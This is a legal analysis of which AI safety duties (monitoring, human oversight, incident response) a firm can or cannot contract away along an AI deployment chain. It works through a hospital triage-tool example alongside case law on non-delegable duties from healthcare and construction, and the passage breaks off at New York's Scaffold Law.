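# Which AI safety duties should be non-delegable along the deployment chain

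## The deployment chain and what a non-delegable duty is

An AI system usually passes through several firms before it reaches the people it affects. The model developer trains a general-purpose model. A vendor builds a product on that model and sells it to a deployer, which uses the product in its own work and may hire a contractor to monitor how it performs. These firms, and any other contractors they hire, form the system's deployment chain.

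Each firm in the chain can use its contracts to pass safety work to a neighbour and make the neighbour pay if the work goes wrong. Older industries also contract out work, as when hospitals hire agencies to supply nurses or shipowners hire yards to make repairs. A hirer that chose its contractor carefully is usually not liable to people the contractor injures. For some work, though, the hirer stays liable however carefully it chose, under what lawyers call a non-delegable duty. Once an AI system is in use, the most important duties are monitoring, human oversight and incident response. Whether a firm can contract out of any of them depends partly on what each firm in the chain can see and do.

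### A hospital and its triage tool

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes one in use at three US emergency departments. It uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and known medical problems to estimate the risk that the patient will need intensive care, emergency surgery or admission. It turns those estimates into a recommended urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a short explanation, and the nurse can assign a different level.

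Patients at levels 1 and 2 go to the front of the queue, while many at levels 4 and 5 go to a fast track for minor cases. After the three departments adopted the tool, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. Either better sorting or a tool that placed some seriously ill people at too low a level would produce a shift like that, so somebody has to find out what caused it.

In the running example, the hospital buys its tool from a vendor. The vendor's software sends the nurse's notes to a language model that a separate developer trained and operates. The hospital has few statisticians, so it pays a monitoring firm to watch the tool's accuracy. The firms see very different parts of the same system.

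| Firm | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own test results, the model's known weaknesses, the text that reaches its servers | The model itself, for all its customers at once |
| Vendor | The tool's inputs and recommendations at every hospital that buys it | The tool's settings, such as the risk at which it recommends level 2 |
| Monitoring firm | Whatever records the hospital and the vendor agree to send | Nothing directly, though it can raise an alarm |
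| Hospital | The patient, the nurse's decision and what happened afterwards | Staffing, training, the intake form, and whether to use the tool at all |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar split across AI supply chains in general. Developers know the limitations of their models but not how customers will use them. The firms in the middle adapt the model for a particular use, and are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The organisation that uses the system understands its own risks best but may never hear of a weakness found further up the chain. Commercial secrecy explains part of this. In other cases nobody knows about the risk, because it arises only when two firms' technologies are combined.

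For example, the hospital might shorten its intake form in the same week that the developer updates its model. Either change alone would be harmless, but together they move some patients with chest pain from level 2 to level 4. The developer has never seen the form, the hospital does not know about the update, and the vendor's servers are running normally.

### What the three duties involve

Monitoring means watching the system in use for errors, drift and misuse, and keeping the records that show them. Drift is a change in performance over time, often because the patients, the equipment or the incoming data have changed. For the triage tool, somebody must save each recommendation with the version of the model that produced it, and later compare the recommendation with how ill the patient turned out to be. Only the hospital has the records of how ill the patient was.

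The comparison is also hard to make. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) checked a commercial tool that looks for bleeding in the brain, using 29,766 head scans from fourteen hospitals. The paper reports that not all vendors monitor how their models perform locally, and that those that do monitor incompletely. Having experts review every case by hand would have cost too much, so the team had nine language models read the radiologists' written reports and treated the result as the truth. The tool's score depended on which models read the reports. It was 0.52 with GPT-4o alone and 0.57 when all nine voted, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Two radiologists also reviewed 1,726 of the reports and found 14% too vague or incomplete to settle whether there was a bleed. A hospital that outsources its monitoring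 therefore also lets the contractor judge what counts as an error.

This work is usually divided according to who has access to which data. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes developers, providers and deployers as each watching for failures in the operational data they have. In healthcare, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), the product's developers track drift and stability while the hospital checks that the tool fits safely into clinical work. Both could miss the chest-pain error, because the developers see a stable system and the hospital sees nurses following the normal routine. This is a monitoring gap, in which no party has both the reason and the means to watch.

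Human oversight requires a person with the competence, information and authority to correct, override or stop the system. At the triage desk, that is a nurse who reads the recommendation, looks at the patient and assigns level 2 where the screen shows 4. Further back, it is a senior clinician who can switch the tool off for the whole department and return to manual triage. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight in terms of who the overseers are, what they can do and what authority they have, and its healthcare case also includes regulators who can restrict a system's use. Formal authority is not enough. Reed and colleagues warn that people who nominally make the final decision may come to rubber-stamp what the AI suggests. A nurse with forty people in the waiting room and ten seconds for each can do little oversight, even if hospital policy makes the nurse responsible for it.

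Incident response begins when somebody suspects a failure. The hospital suspends the tool and preserves its logs before an update overwrites them. Staff then search the records for chest-pain patients the tool gave too low a priority, and call back those who went home. Somebody tells the patients and the regulator, and somebody tells the vendor, whose other customers may have the same problem. The vendor can restore the old version of the model, but it can't call the patients because it doesn't have their names. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), a set of interview questions for outside assessors, includes questions for an organisation's leaders about who is monitoring the system, what would make them shut it down and how they track incidents. In a chain of four firms, each firm could easily give a different answer to each question.

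### Task, cost and answerability

A contract that "transfers responsibility" for monitoring may be meant to transfer any of three things: the task itself, the cost of failure (who bears the financial loss if the work goes wrong), or answerability (whom the injured person can sue and whom the regulator can call to account). *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) uses a related idea when it defines accountability as an obligation to answer for what one did or failed to do, and separates the party that must answer from the "forum" that may demand the answer.

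The task, the cost of mistakes and answerability can each move without the others. When the hospital hires the monitoring firm, the task moves to the firm. If the contract excludes the firm's liability for mistakes, the hospital still bears their cost. The hospital also remains answerable if its duty to its patients is non-delegable.

The hospital could instead do its own monitoring, with the vendor promising to reimburse any damages that the tool's errors cause. A promise to cover another party's losses or liabilities is an indemnity. It moves the cost to the vendor, but the hospital still has to do the monitoring, and patients still sue the hospital. This creates a moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A hospital that expects full reimbursement has less reason to pay for a second analyst, though it still has some, since the indemnity will not restore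 its reputation or its patients' health. Excluding the monitoring firm's liability creates the same problem for the firm, which then loses little if it monitors badly.

Answerability is the hardest to move by contract alone, because the patient and the regulator never signed the contract. Usually the law has to allow it. For example, a statute might let a hospital register its vendor as the tool's legal operator, so that patients' claims and regulators' questions go to the vendor. If the hospital's nurses still did all the checking and the hospital agreed to refund whatever the vendor paid out, answerability would move to the vendor while the task and the cost stayed with the hospital.

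### The contractor rule and its exception

Suppose the monitoring firm's software did catch the chest-pain error, but an analyst at the firm closed the alert without reading it. A patient at level 4 waited three hours during a heart attack and suffered permanent damage. Can the patient recover compensation from the hospital?

Under the ordinary rule of the common law, the judge-made law of England, Australia, most of the United States and elsewhere, the hospital is not liable for the monitoring firm's carelessness, provided that the hospital itself took care, for instance in choosing the firm. The firm is an independent contractor, someone hired to produce a result who is not the hirer's employee. The Ninth Circuit's *4.14 Independent Contractor*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, states that the hirer is "not liable to others for the acts or omissions of the independent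 contractor." This is because negligence law generally holds people liable only for their own carelessness. The patient could still sue the monitoring firm.

The commentary to the same instruction excludes non-delegable duties from the rule. Three of the judges in the High Court of Australia's *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026) explained that an ordinary duty requires its holder to take reasonable care, while a non-delegable duty requires its holder to ensure that reasonable care is taken, including by anyone who performs the function on its behalf. If the hospital owes the patient a non-delegable duty that covers watching the triage tool, the analyst's carelessness puts the hospital in breach, even if its hiring process was faultless.

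English courts recognise such duties mainly where the work is hazardous or where the defendant has people such as patients or schoolchildren in their care. The UK Supreme Court set out five features that identify the second kind in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a case about a ten-year-old who suffered a brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor.

Two related doctrines often lead to the same payment as a non-delegable duty and are easily confused with it. Vicarious liability is liability for another person's wrong because of one's relationship to that person, typically as employer. If the careless analyst had been on the hospital's staff, the hospital would be vicariously liable without having broken any duty of its own, whereas under a non-delegable duty it has broken its own duty. The difference can greatly change the award. In *AA*, a man whom a priest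 had abused as a boy in 1969 won A$636,480 at trial on the basis of vicarious liability. That basis did not survive on appeal, but the High Court of Australia held the diocese liable under a non-delegable duty instead. A statutory limit on damages applied to that liability and reduced the award to A$335,960.

A hospital also cannot be vicariously liable for the triage tool itself, because vicarious liability requires wrongdoing by another legal person, and an AI system is not a legal person. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, took this view in 2026. The taskforce added that the holder of a non-delegable duty is still likely to be liable if AI causes harm that the holder had a duty to prevent, even if the decision to use the AI was not negligent.

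Strict liability goes further, since the injured person need not show that anybody was careless. Under a strict rule, the hospital would pay even if the analyst had studied the alert with perfect care and the fault had been undiscoverable. Liability for breach of a non-delegable duty, at least in its classic form, still depends on someone who did the work having failed to take care. The term "strict liability" is not always used this way. Law and Religion Australia's *Strict liability for abuse committed by non-employees* (2026) applies it to the *AA* decision, which makes sense from the diocese's side because it had to pay whether or not it was itself at fault. AI makes the distinction between strict liability and non-delegable duties harder to maintain, because a tool can produce a bad recommendation without any person in the chain having been careless.

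### Why "non-delegable" misleads

Despite the name, the holder of a non-delegable duty can have others do the work. In *Woodland*, Lord Sumption wrote that the work behind such a duty "may well be delegable, and usually is". Sometimes delegating it is the only responsible course. Lord Sumption discusses a 1938 case about coal mine safety, in which Lord Macmillan said that an owner without the technical qualifications to manage the work *must* perform the duty through somebody who has them. A hospital without statisticians is in much the same position with its triage tool.

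The duty holder may also often recover what it pays. In *Hughes v Percival* (1883), a builder working on one house cut into the wall it shared with the house next door, and both houses partly collapsed. The owner who had hired him was liable to the neighbour, although Lord Blackburn observed that the owner had been free to employ a builder and take an indemnity from him. Even without an indemnity, the duty holder may have a right of contribution, which lets one liable party recover some or all of its payment from another party liable for the same damage. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports the taskforce's opinion, which does not bind the courts, that a body liable under a non-delegable duty could seek contribution from an AI developer that was at fault.

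Some lawyers would drop the term. *Liability for Independent Contractors in Contract and Tort* (2015) calls it the "so-called" non-delegable duty and argues that, because businesses and public bodies outsource so much, there is a case for openly recognising vicarious liability for contractors. In 1956 the legal scholar Glanville Williams attacked the whole idea, arguing that liability should rest with whoever was at fault and that contractors were often far richer than the people who hired them. Lady Hale replied in *Woodland* that large organisations now outsource to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. Both descriptions fit an AI chain. The model developer may be many times richer than the hospital, while the monitoring firm may be a start-up that one serious claim would bankrupt. An indemnity from such a start-up is worth very little, and a patient who could sue only the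 start-up would bear the loss.

Another objection, from Reed and colleagues, is that placing the whole burden on one firm makes it liable for things it can neither know nor control. The UK Supreme Court had already accepted that consequence. Lord Sumption explained that the holder of a non-delegable duty is liable even if it has no control over the place where the injury happens. Its liability depends on its control over the injured person and the responsibility it took on. For the hospital, the objection seems weaker than it first looks, because it can refuse to buy a tool whose vendor will not share logs or announce updates. The objection is much stronger where every vendor offers the same terms and no buyer is large enough to change them.

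### Duties to patients and duties to regulators

The duty discussed so far is one that the hospital owes to its patient in private law. The patient must have suffered harm and must bring a claim, and receives damages if it succeeds. Firms also owe duties that a regulator enforces. There, "non-delegable" means, more loosely, that a regulated firm cannot excuse its own failure by pointing to a supplier. Although Reed and colleagues have doubts about liability without control, they would keep the regulated user of an AI system primarily responsible, with more attention to the firms further up the chain. Public bodies are in a similar position when they contract out their functions. The legal scholar A. C. L. Davies, quoted in *Liability for Independent Contractors in Contract and Tort*, writes that such a body "remains legally and politically accountable" for the powers and duties it hands to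 a contractor.

A regulator can usually act before anyone is harmed. It may not need to prove carelessness if the rule only requires a report within a set number of days and the report came late. It can issue orders and revoke licences as well as impose fines, and a firm cannot use an indemnity to recover a lost licence. Legislatures can also decide in advance which firm in the chain must do what, as the EU did when it gave providers and deployers separate duties in its AI Act.

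The two kinds of duty can overlap. According to *Woodland*, a body required by statute to perform some function may be liable in private law for a contractor's carelessness in performing it. But an organisation can also meet one duty and breach the other in a single event. If the hospital reports the chest-pain failure on the day it learns of it, the regulator may have no complaint, but the hospital may still owe the patient damages because somebody else's analyst closed an alert without reading it.

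## Hospitals: answering for outsourced care and for AI diagnostic tools

English hospitals did not always answer for the people who treated their patients. In *Hillyer v St Bartholomew's Hospital* (1909), a patient woke from an anaesthetic with a burned arm. The Court of Appeal held that the hospital had undertaken only to choose competent doctors and nurses, and was not responsible for how they used their professional skill. Part of the reasoning was that a hospital's governors could not tell a surgeon how to operate. Buyers of AI tools can now make a similar argument about models they cannot inspect.

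The Court of Appeal moved away from that view in *Gold v Essex County Council* (1942), where a radiographer at a council hospital injured a young girl's face while treating her warts with radiation. Lord Greene began with what the hospital had undertaken to do for the girl. Low (*Non-delegable Duty of Care*, 2015) quotes his principle that, once a court has determined the extent of that obligation, whoever took it on "cannot escape liability because he has employed another person" to carry it out.

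In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), a man went into hospital with two stiff fingers and came out with four stiff fingers. Lord Justice Denning thought the hospital was liable for its doctors' carelessness whether they were employees or contractors. The other two judges held the hospital liable on the narrower ground that the doctors were on the staff, so the result did not depend on Denning's wider principle. The country's highest court did not adopt that principle for another sixty years.

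### The swimming lesson

That happened in the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), also cited as *Woodland v Essex County Council*. In July 2000 a class from an Essex junior school went to a local pool for a lesson that was part of the national curriculum. A class teacher went with them, but the swimming teacher and the lifeguard came from Direct Swimming Services, a small business under contract to the council. A ten-year-old girl got into difficulties in the water and suffered a serious brain injury from lack of oxygen. Before any trial of the facts, the lower courts threw out her claim that the council owed her a non-delegable duty. The Supreme Court unanimously restored it.

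Lord Sumption held that such a duty arises where five features are present:

1. The claimant is especially vulnerable, or depends on the defendant for protection against the risk of injury.
2. The two already had a relationship that put the claimant in the defendant's care, and from which a court can impute to the defendant a positive duty to protect the claimant.
3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant does the work itself or through others.
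4. The defendant has handed a third party some function that is an integral part of that duty, and the third party is exercising the defendant's care of the claimant and the control that goes with it.
5. The third party was careless in performing that very function, and not merely in some side matter.

A patient at the triage desk easily meets the conditions about vulnerability, relationship and lack of choice. The last condition would rule out a claim against the hospital if the vendor's technician dropped a monitor on a patient's foot while installing the software. It is difficult to say whether a software vendor, or an analyst who watches alerts from an office in another city, is exercising the hospital's care of the patient.

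Lord Sumption justified the duty by comparing it to a contract. A private hospital that agrees to treat someone carefully breaks its promise if a doctor it hires is careless, because it promised that the treatment would be careful, whoever provided it. The NHS, the UK's public health service, does the same work, and he thought the only difference was that its patients don't pay.

Lady Hale made a similar point by imagining three ten-year-olds who suffer the same injury in the same kind of lesson. The first attends an expensive private school and can sue it for breach of contract. The second attends a large state school that employs its own swimming staff, so vicarious liability applies. The third attends a state-funded faith school that hires a contractor, and without a non-delegable duty she has no claim against the school. Lady Hale thought the public would find that result perplexing.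 The comparison applies equally to the analyst who closed the chest-pain alert, since without a non-delegable duty the patient's rights would depend on who employed the analyst.

The council's lawyers also worried that a new liability could be expensive for public bodies, which were outsourcing to save money. Lord Sumption agreed that courts should be "sensitive about imposing unreasonable financial burdens" on critical public services. He thought this burden reasonable, partly because the law has long protected vulnerable people and parents have no say in how a school arranges its lessons. The duty is also limited to functions the school has taken on, generally in school hours. A school would not be liable for a careless bus driver or for the staff of a museum its pupils visit, because it has not given those people control over the children.

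Lady Hale added that before outsourcing was common, the careless teacher would usually have been an employee and the council would have been vicariously liable. On this view, the decision mostly restored a liability that councils had avoided by contracting out. Her argument applies at least as well to automation. A hospital that replaces an employee's judgement with software also avoids vicarious liability for that judgement, because software is not a legal person.

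Low doubts that the decision made non-delegable duties more common. Courts had already recognised several categories of them, and if every category must now have all five features, some may have become narrower. It is also unclear whether courts must separately ask if the duty would be fair, just and reasonable in every case, or only in cases about public services. The girl won at trial in 2015, when the High Court found that the swimming teacher and the lifeguard had both been careless, which made the council liable.

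### Morgan's criticism

The legal scholar Jonathan Morgan rejected the comparison with contract in *Liability for Independent Contractors in Contract and Tort*. A firm that signs a contract answers for its subcontractors because of what it promised, and it can set its price accordingly, but the council had promised the girl nothing. Morgan thought that "assumption of responsibility", the other idea behind the decision, did not help either. One possible reason is that Lord Sumption's wording lets a court impute the assumption to a defendant that never made one. Morgan also objected that the Supreme Court ignored the parties' insurance arrangements, which the Court of Appeal had considered when it ruled for the council.

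Morgan wanted judges to address the case for vicarious liability directly instead. The justification for liability determines how far it extends. If outsourcing is itself the reason, a shop that hires a careless firm to monitor its AI system should answer to its customers too. If the reason is that the defendant has taken on responsibility towards vulnerable people, liability reaches hospitals, schools and care homes but few other deployers. The court in *Woodland* chose the second justification, so most businesses that use AI fall outside this category of non-delegable duty.

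### A laboratory, a screening programme and a dental practice

Even a hospital is not liable for every contractor's negligence. In *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2009), a couple living in Jordan both carried the gene for beta thalassaemia, a serious blood disorder. When the woman became pregnant, her doctor there sent a tissue sample to King's College Hospital in London to test whether the foetus had the disease. The hospital passed the sample to an independent laboratory, which was supposed to grow foetal cells for the test but grew the mother's cells instead. The hospital reported that the foetus was unaffected, but the child had the disease.

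The Court of Appeal held that the hospital was not liable for the laboratory's carelessness. The earlier cases concerned people whom a hospital had taken into its care, whereas King's had never admitted Mrs Farraj and had only her sample. Lord Justice Sedley also urged caution about extending the employer's non-delegable duty, which he called a "palliative concept", to other relationships. Judges had developed that duty to get round a rule that stopped workers suing their employer over a fellow worker's carelessness, and Parliament abolished the rule in 1948.

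The Court of Appeal had drawn a similar distinction in 2004, after the Ministry of Defence closed its military hospitals in Germany and transferred their work to German ones. It held that the ministry owed no non-delegable duty for the treatment that British families received there, because the ministry had arranged for other hospitals to treat them and had not undertaken to treat them itself.

Ireland's Supreme Court reached a different result about laboratories in *Morrissey v Health Service Executive* (2020). Ruth Morrissey had cervical cancer, and private laboratories had mishandled her smear slides from the national screening programme. The court held that the Health Service Executive, which ran the programme, was liable for the laboratories' negligence. The trial judge had accepted Lord Sumption's five-part test.

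The laboratories in the two cases did similar work, but the organisations that hired them had taken on different responsibilities. The Irish health service had invited Morrissey into its own screening programme, while King's had agreed to test a sample from somebody else's patient. The type of work a contractor does therefore does not determine whether the hirer is liable.

In *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), a woman sued the former owner of a dental practice over treatment by several dentists, most of whom were self-employed associates. The Court of Appeal held that the owner was not vicariously liable for the associates, who chose their own hours, paid their own tax and made their own clinical decisions. But he still owed the patient a non-delegable duty, so he would be liable if they had been careless. He owed this duty because she was a patient of his practice, he held the NHS contract for her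 treatment, and she could not control whether he treated her himself or left it to an associate. She did not have to be unconscious or gravely ill to count as vulnerable.

### Laboratory, clinician or equipment?

The vendor of an AI diagnostic tool resembles the laboratory in *Farraj* in some respects. It never meets the patient, works on data the hospital sends, and returns a result for someone else to act on. But the patient is usually in the hospital at the time, which makes the hospital's position closer to the Irish screening programme's. *Farraj* would be a much better defence for a hospital that ran its AI tool on scans sent in by a foreign clinic.

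How far an AI tool resembles a clinician depends on how staff use its output. Some tools mark suspicious patches on scans that a radiologist then reads in full, but a triage tool's recommendation may determine how long a patient waits and which doctor sees them. If nurses accept nearly every recommendation without much thought, it becomes easier to argue that the vendor is providing part of the hospital's care of its patients.

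A hospital could reply that it bought equipment and delegated nothing. The best authority for that argument is *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), in which a chip of metal flew off a badly hardened tool and injured a worker's eye. His employer owed him a non-delegable duty of care, but the House of Lords held that the duty did not cover carelessness by the tool's manufacturer, because the employer had bought the tool from a reputable supplier and had no reason to suspect a fault. Parliament reversed that result for employees in 1969, but the statute does not cover patients.

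The *Davie* argument is strongest for something like a thermometer, which gives a nurse a number to use in working out how urgent the case is. The triage tool assesses urgency itself, which the hospital would otherwise pay a nurse to do. Its vendor also runs the software on its own servers and changes it every few months, which looks more like a continuing service than the sale of a tool.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's answer

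The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 Legal Statement on liability for AI harms, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, discusses non-delegable duties. The consultation version covered only vicarious liability, according to Mills & Reeve. In the final version's example at paragraph 36, an NHS Trust, a public body that runs hospitals, buys a diagnostic tool from a firm and uses it to care for patients. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the Trust cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect was the developer's fault.

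*You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) gives the taskforce's reason, that diagnosis is integral to the healthcare the Trust has assumed responsibility for providing. This reasoning resembles Lord Sumption's test and treats the tool more like a clinician than a laboratory. It also suggests an answer to the *Davie* argument, because a hospital undertakes to diagnose its patients, whereas an employer does not undertake to make tools for its workers.

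The same reasoning may apply to the monitoring firm, though less certainly. If diagnosis is part of the care the hospital owes, checking that the diagnostic tool still works is hard to separate from that care. An analyst who receives live alerts about people in the waiting room is taking part in their care. But a firm that reviews last quarter's records has no control over any patient, and a court might well treat it like the bus driver and the museum.

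A Trust that pays the patient can seek contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, in whatever share a court considers just and equitable. If the Trust pays a patient £500,000 and the court assigns 60% of the responsibility to the developer, the Trust recovers £300,000. But *New tech old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) points out that contract terms may limit or prevent such a claim. If the purchase contract caps the developer's total liability to the Trust at £80,000, the Trust bears the other £420,000.

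Contribution also depends on the vendor itself being liable to the patient. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks that the developer of a specialised tool may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model is less likely to owe one, because the model has so many possible uses that a particular use may be hard to foresee. The vendor can be in what A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle", exposed to claims from its customers but unable to pass the cost on to the model developer.

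The taskforce also suggests that a vendor is more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has issued updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman notes that this could discourage vendors from fixing their products, but expects the effect to be small, since a vendor that withholds a needed update is more likely to cause harm and to be found careless. A defendant can also lose its case because of poor record-keeping. Mandagere explains that if a firm should have recorded a tool's inputs and did not, a court may judge the injured person's evidence generously and the firm's critically.

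The statement does not bind any court, and the taskforce warns that it "is not intended to be legal advice". Judges may still follow it. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, says in Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* that the statement attempts to provide "much needed legal certainty" in an area with few decided cases. In 2019 an English judge adopted the taskforce's earlier analysis of whether bitcoin is property. Even so, paragraph 36 is a prediction about what a court would decide, and a Trust with enough at stake could ask a judge to apply *Davie*.

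### When nobody was careless

Suppose the developer and the vendor both tested an update properly, the hospital chose its tool well and trained its nurses, and the tool still gave the wrong result for a rare combination of symptoms that nobody had reason to test. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce thinks a Trust could be liable for a fault in such a tool even after taking all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. Taken alone, that view might suggest the patient would win here too.

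But those are the Trust's own steps, and Lord Sumption's test still requires carelessness by whoever performed the function. Mandagere reports that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict. If everyone in the chain took reasonable care, the hospital has probably not breached its duty, and the patient may have no claim against anyone.

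A court could avoid this result by asking whether a competent nurse would have made the same recommendation as the tool. That test would fit the idea that the tool has taken over part of the nurse's job, and it would also come close to strict liability.

Product liability law does not reliably fill the gap. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for injuries from defective products, but it probably does not cover software supplied on its own. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) suggests that a radiology machine with built-in AI might count as a product while a chatbot would not. Two patients harmed by the same model could therefore have different rights if one hospital bought it as part of a scanner and the other bought it as a subscription. The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms to Parliament, is reviewing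 the definition of a product. EU lawmakers have already changed theirs to include software.

Lawyers disagree about who would suffer most from this. Clyde & Co describes how a patient's claim could fail because the doctor reasonably relied on a wrong output. Bevan Brittan's *AI in healthcare* reports that Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, argues that clinicians risk being held liable even when a defective AI system caused the harm. Both outcomes are possible, because a patient who cannot sue the software company has a strong incentive to argue that the doctor should have noticed the error, and the court may or may not agree. Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck* adds that the status of software is not entirely settled in England and Wales.

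Good monitoring would make the gap smaller. If an update starts sending patients with chest pain to level 4, perhaps nobody could have protected the first patient, but somebody with access to the records should have noticed by the fortieth. Failing to notice is ordinary carelessness, and the hospital may have to answer for it. The first patient's compensation would still have to come from strict liability or from a no-fault scheme such as New Zealand's, which covers many treatment injuries.

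### Deliberate wrongs by a delegate

In February 2026, the High Court of Australia extended the non-delegable duty to harm that a delegate does on purpose. In *New South Wales v Lepore* (2003), most members of the court had refused to make a school authority liable under such a duty for a teacher's sexual abuse of a pupil. The 2026 case, *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church*, concerned a priest's abuse of a boy in 1969. The plaintiff could not rely on vicarious liability because the court had confined it to employees in 2024 and the priest was not an employee.

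The decision rests on the responsibility that the diocese had assumed for the boy. Someone who abuses a child while looking after him on the diocese's behalf has failed to take reasonable care of him, and it would be odd if the diocese were liable for a moment's inattention but not for an assault. English judges had long accepted a similar result for property. In *Morris v C. W. Martin & Sons*, in the 1960s, a fur cleaner was liable for the theft of a customer's mink stole by the employee entrusted with it. In *Woodland*, Lord Sumption cited Lord Denning's analysis of that case as an example of a duty to see that others take care.

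*AA* does not bind English courts, and Lord Sumption's five features mention only negligence. If English judges followed *AA*, a hospital could be liable for an analyst who deleted alerts to meet a target as well as for one who closed them unread. It probably would not be liable under this rule for a hacker who altered the triage tool's output, because a hacker performs no function on the hospital's behalf. In that case, the patient would have to show that the hospital or one of its contractors had been careless about security.

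### The American Medical Association's framework

Patients in the United States have less certain protection, because liability for contractor doctors varies from state to state. Courts often hold a hospital liable if it let the patient believe that the doctor worked for it. Alaska's Supreme Court went further in *Jackson v. Power* (1987) and held that a hospital's duty to provide emergency care was non-delegable. The legislature later let hospitals avoid liability for contractor doctors if they told patients about the arrangement and the doctors carried insurance, so liability could shift only to someone able to pay.

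The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, published a proposal for clinical AI on 29 October 2026. In its press release, the AMA describes the aim as "clear accountability to protect patients". The framework gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and the healthcare organisations that deploy the tools (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Doctors, in the AMA's view, should not be expected to protect patients from harm by AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. The framework covers decisions and actions involving AI as well as AI failures (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*).

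Lord Sumption's approach in *Woodland* gives the patient a single defendant to sue, which must then recover what it can from the others. The AMA instead assigns responsibility for each kind of failure to a particular party. Used alone, that approach could leave an injured patient to work out whether the model, the hospital's settings or the doctor's decision caused the harm, when the evidence is in the defendants' own logs. The two approaches can be combined by making the hospital answerable to the patient and using the AMA's division to decide who finally pays.

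Contracts can disrupt that final division. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses can require the hospital or medical practice to cover the vendor's losses when a patient sues. The customer then pays for defects in a model it could not inspect, which creates a moral hazard for the vendor. This objection is consistent with the AMA's 2019 policy that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, carry insurance for them and say so in their contracts with users.

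In the second week of November, the association, which represents doctors, next called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when AI products injure patients, according to *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Such a shield makes sense where a doctor could not have caught the error. But in a state where the hospital is not liable for contractors, the doctor may be the only defendant a patient can realistically sue, so a law that protects the doctor would also need to make the hospital or the vendor answerable.

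## Construction: site safety and the laws that void indemnities

Construction, like AI deployment, involves a chain of firms. An owner hires a main contractor, which hires subcontractors, and any of them can endanger workers employed by another firm. Courts and legislatures have spent more than a century deciding who is responsible for those workers' safety. Some legislatures have also restricted the contracts that firms use to pass the cost of liability to one another.

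### A safe system of work

The leading British case, *Wilsons and Clyde Coal v English* (1937), arose from an accident in a Scottish coal mine. Mr English had been repairing an airway and was heading to the pit bottom when somebody started the haulage machinery. He tried to reach a refuge hole, but a train of coal wagons crushed him against the side of the road. The company argued that he could have taken another route or warned the person in charge of the machinery. Forbes Solicitors' *Back To Basics* (2026) explains that the company also argued it had left the safety of the working system to an experienced employee.

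That second argument was serious in 1937, because workers could not yet sue their employer over a fellow worker's carelessness. The House of Lords unanimously rejected it, holding that an employer owes its workers a safe system of work and remains responsible if the person it puts in charge of that system does the job badly. The system is how the employer organises the work, including when the haulage runs, who may be on the road at the time and what warning they get.

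In *Kondis v State Transport Authority* (1984), the High Court of Australia applied the duty to work by an outside contractor. The authority was dismantling a frame at a Melbourne rail yard in 1975 and had hired a crane with an operator, Clissold, who worked for the hire firm, according to Case Judgments' *Anastasios Kondis v State Transport Authority*. While extending the crane's arm, Clissold let a metal rod fall without warning, and it hit Kondis, one of the authority's workers.

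The court held that the authority was not vicariously liable for Clissold, who was not its employee, but that it had breached its own duty. Clissold decided how to do that part of the job, and he had not adopted a safe method. Justice Murphy thought a safe system would at least have required a warning before the rod dropped. Justice Mason saw nothing unfair in the result, since an employer that makes people work under an unsafe system should bear the consequences.

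The duty covers the method of work, so it may not extend to every careless act. If the authority had fenced off the area and required a warning, and Clissold had forgotten to give it, Kondis would have had a harder case.

Suppose a builder replaces the worker who watches the crane's load with a vendor's AI camera, which sounds an alarm when anyone walks underneath. After complaints about the noise, a vendor technician turns the sensitivity down too far. The alarm has become part of the site's system of work, so under *Kondis* the builder would probably be liable to a worker hit by a falling load, even though it did not employ the technician.

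An employer in that position can still try to recover its money. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Management Corporation Strata Title Plan No 3322 v Tiong Aik Construction* (2016) describes an earlier case in which an explosion on a ship badly injured several workers. Their employer sought an indemnity from the shipowner, which had been careless. The court in that case first held that the employer could itself be liable to the workers, because it could not delegate its duty to provide a safe system of work, even on somebody else's ship.

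### New York's Scaffold Law

New York puts liability on firms that may have had no part in organising the work. Section 240(1) of the state's Labor Law, widely known as the Scaffold Law, requires "all contractors and owners and their agents" to provide scaffolds, ladders, hoists, ropes and other devices that give workers proper protection (New York State Senate, *Scaffolding and other devices for use of employees*, 2014). The law covers construction, demolition, repair, alteration, painting and cleaning. Owners of one- and two-family homes are exempt if they do not direct or control the work.

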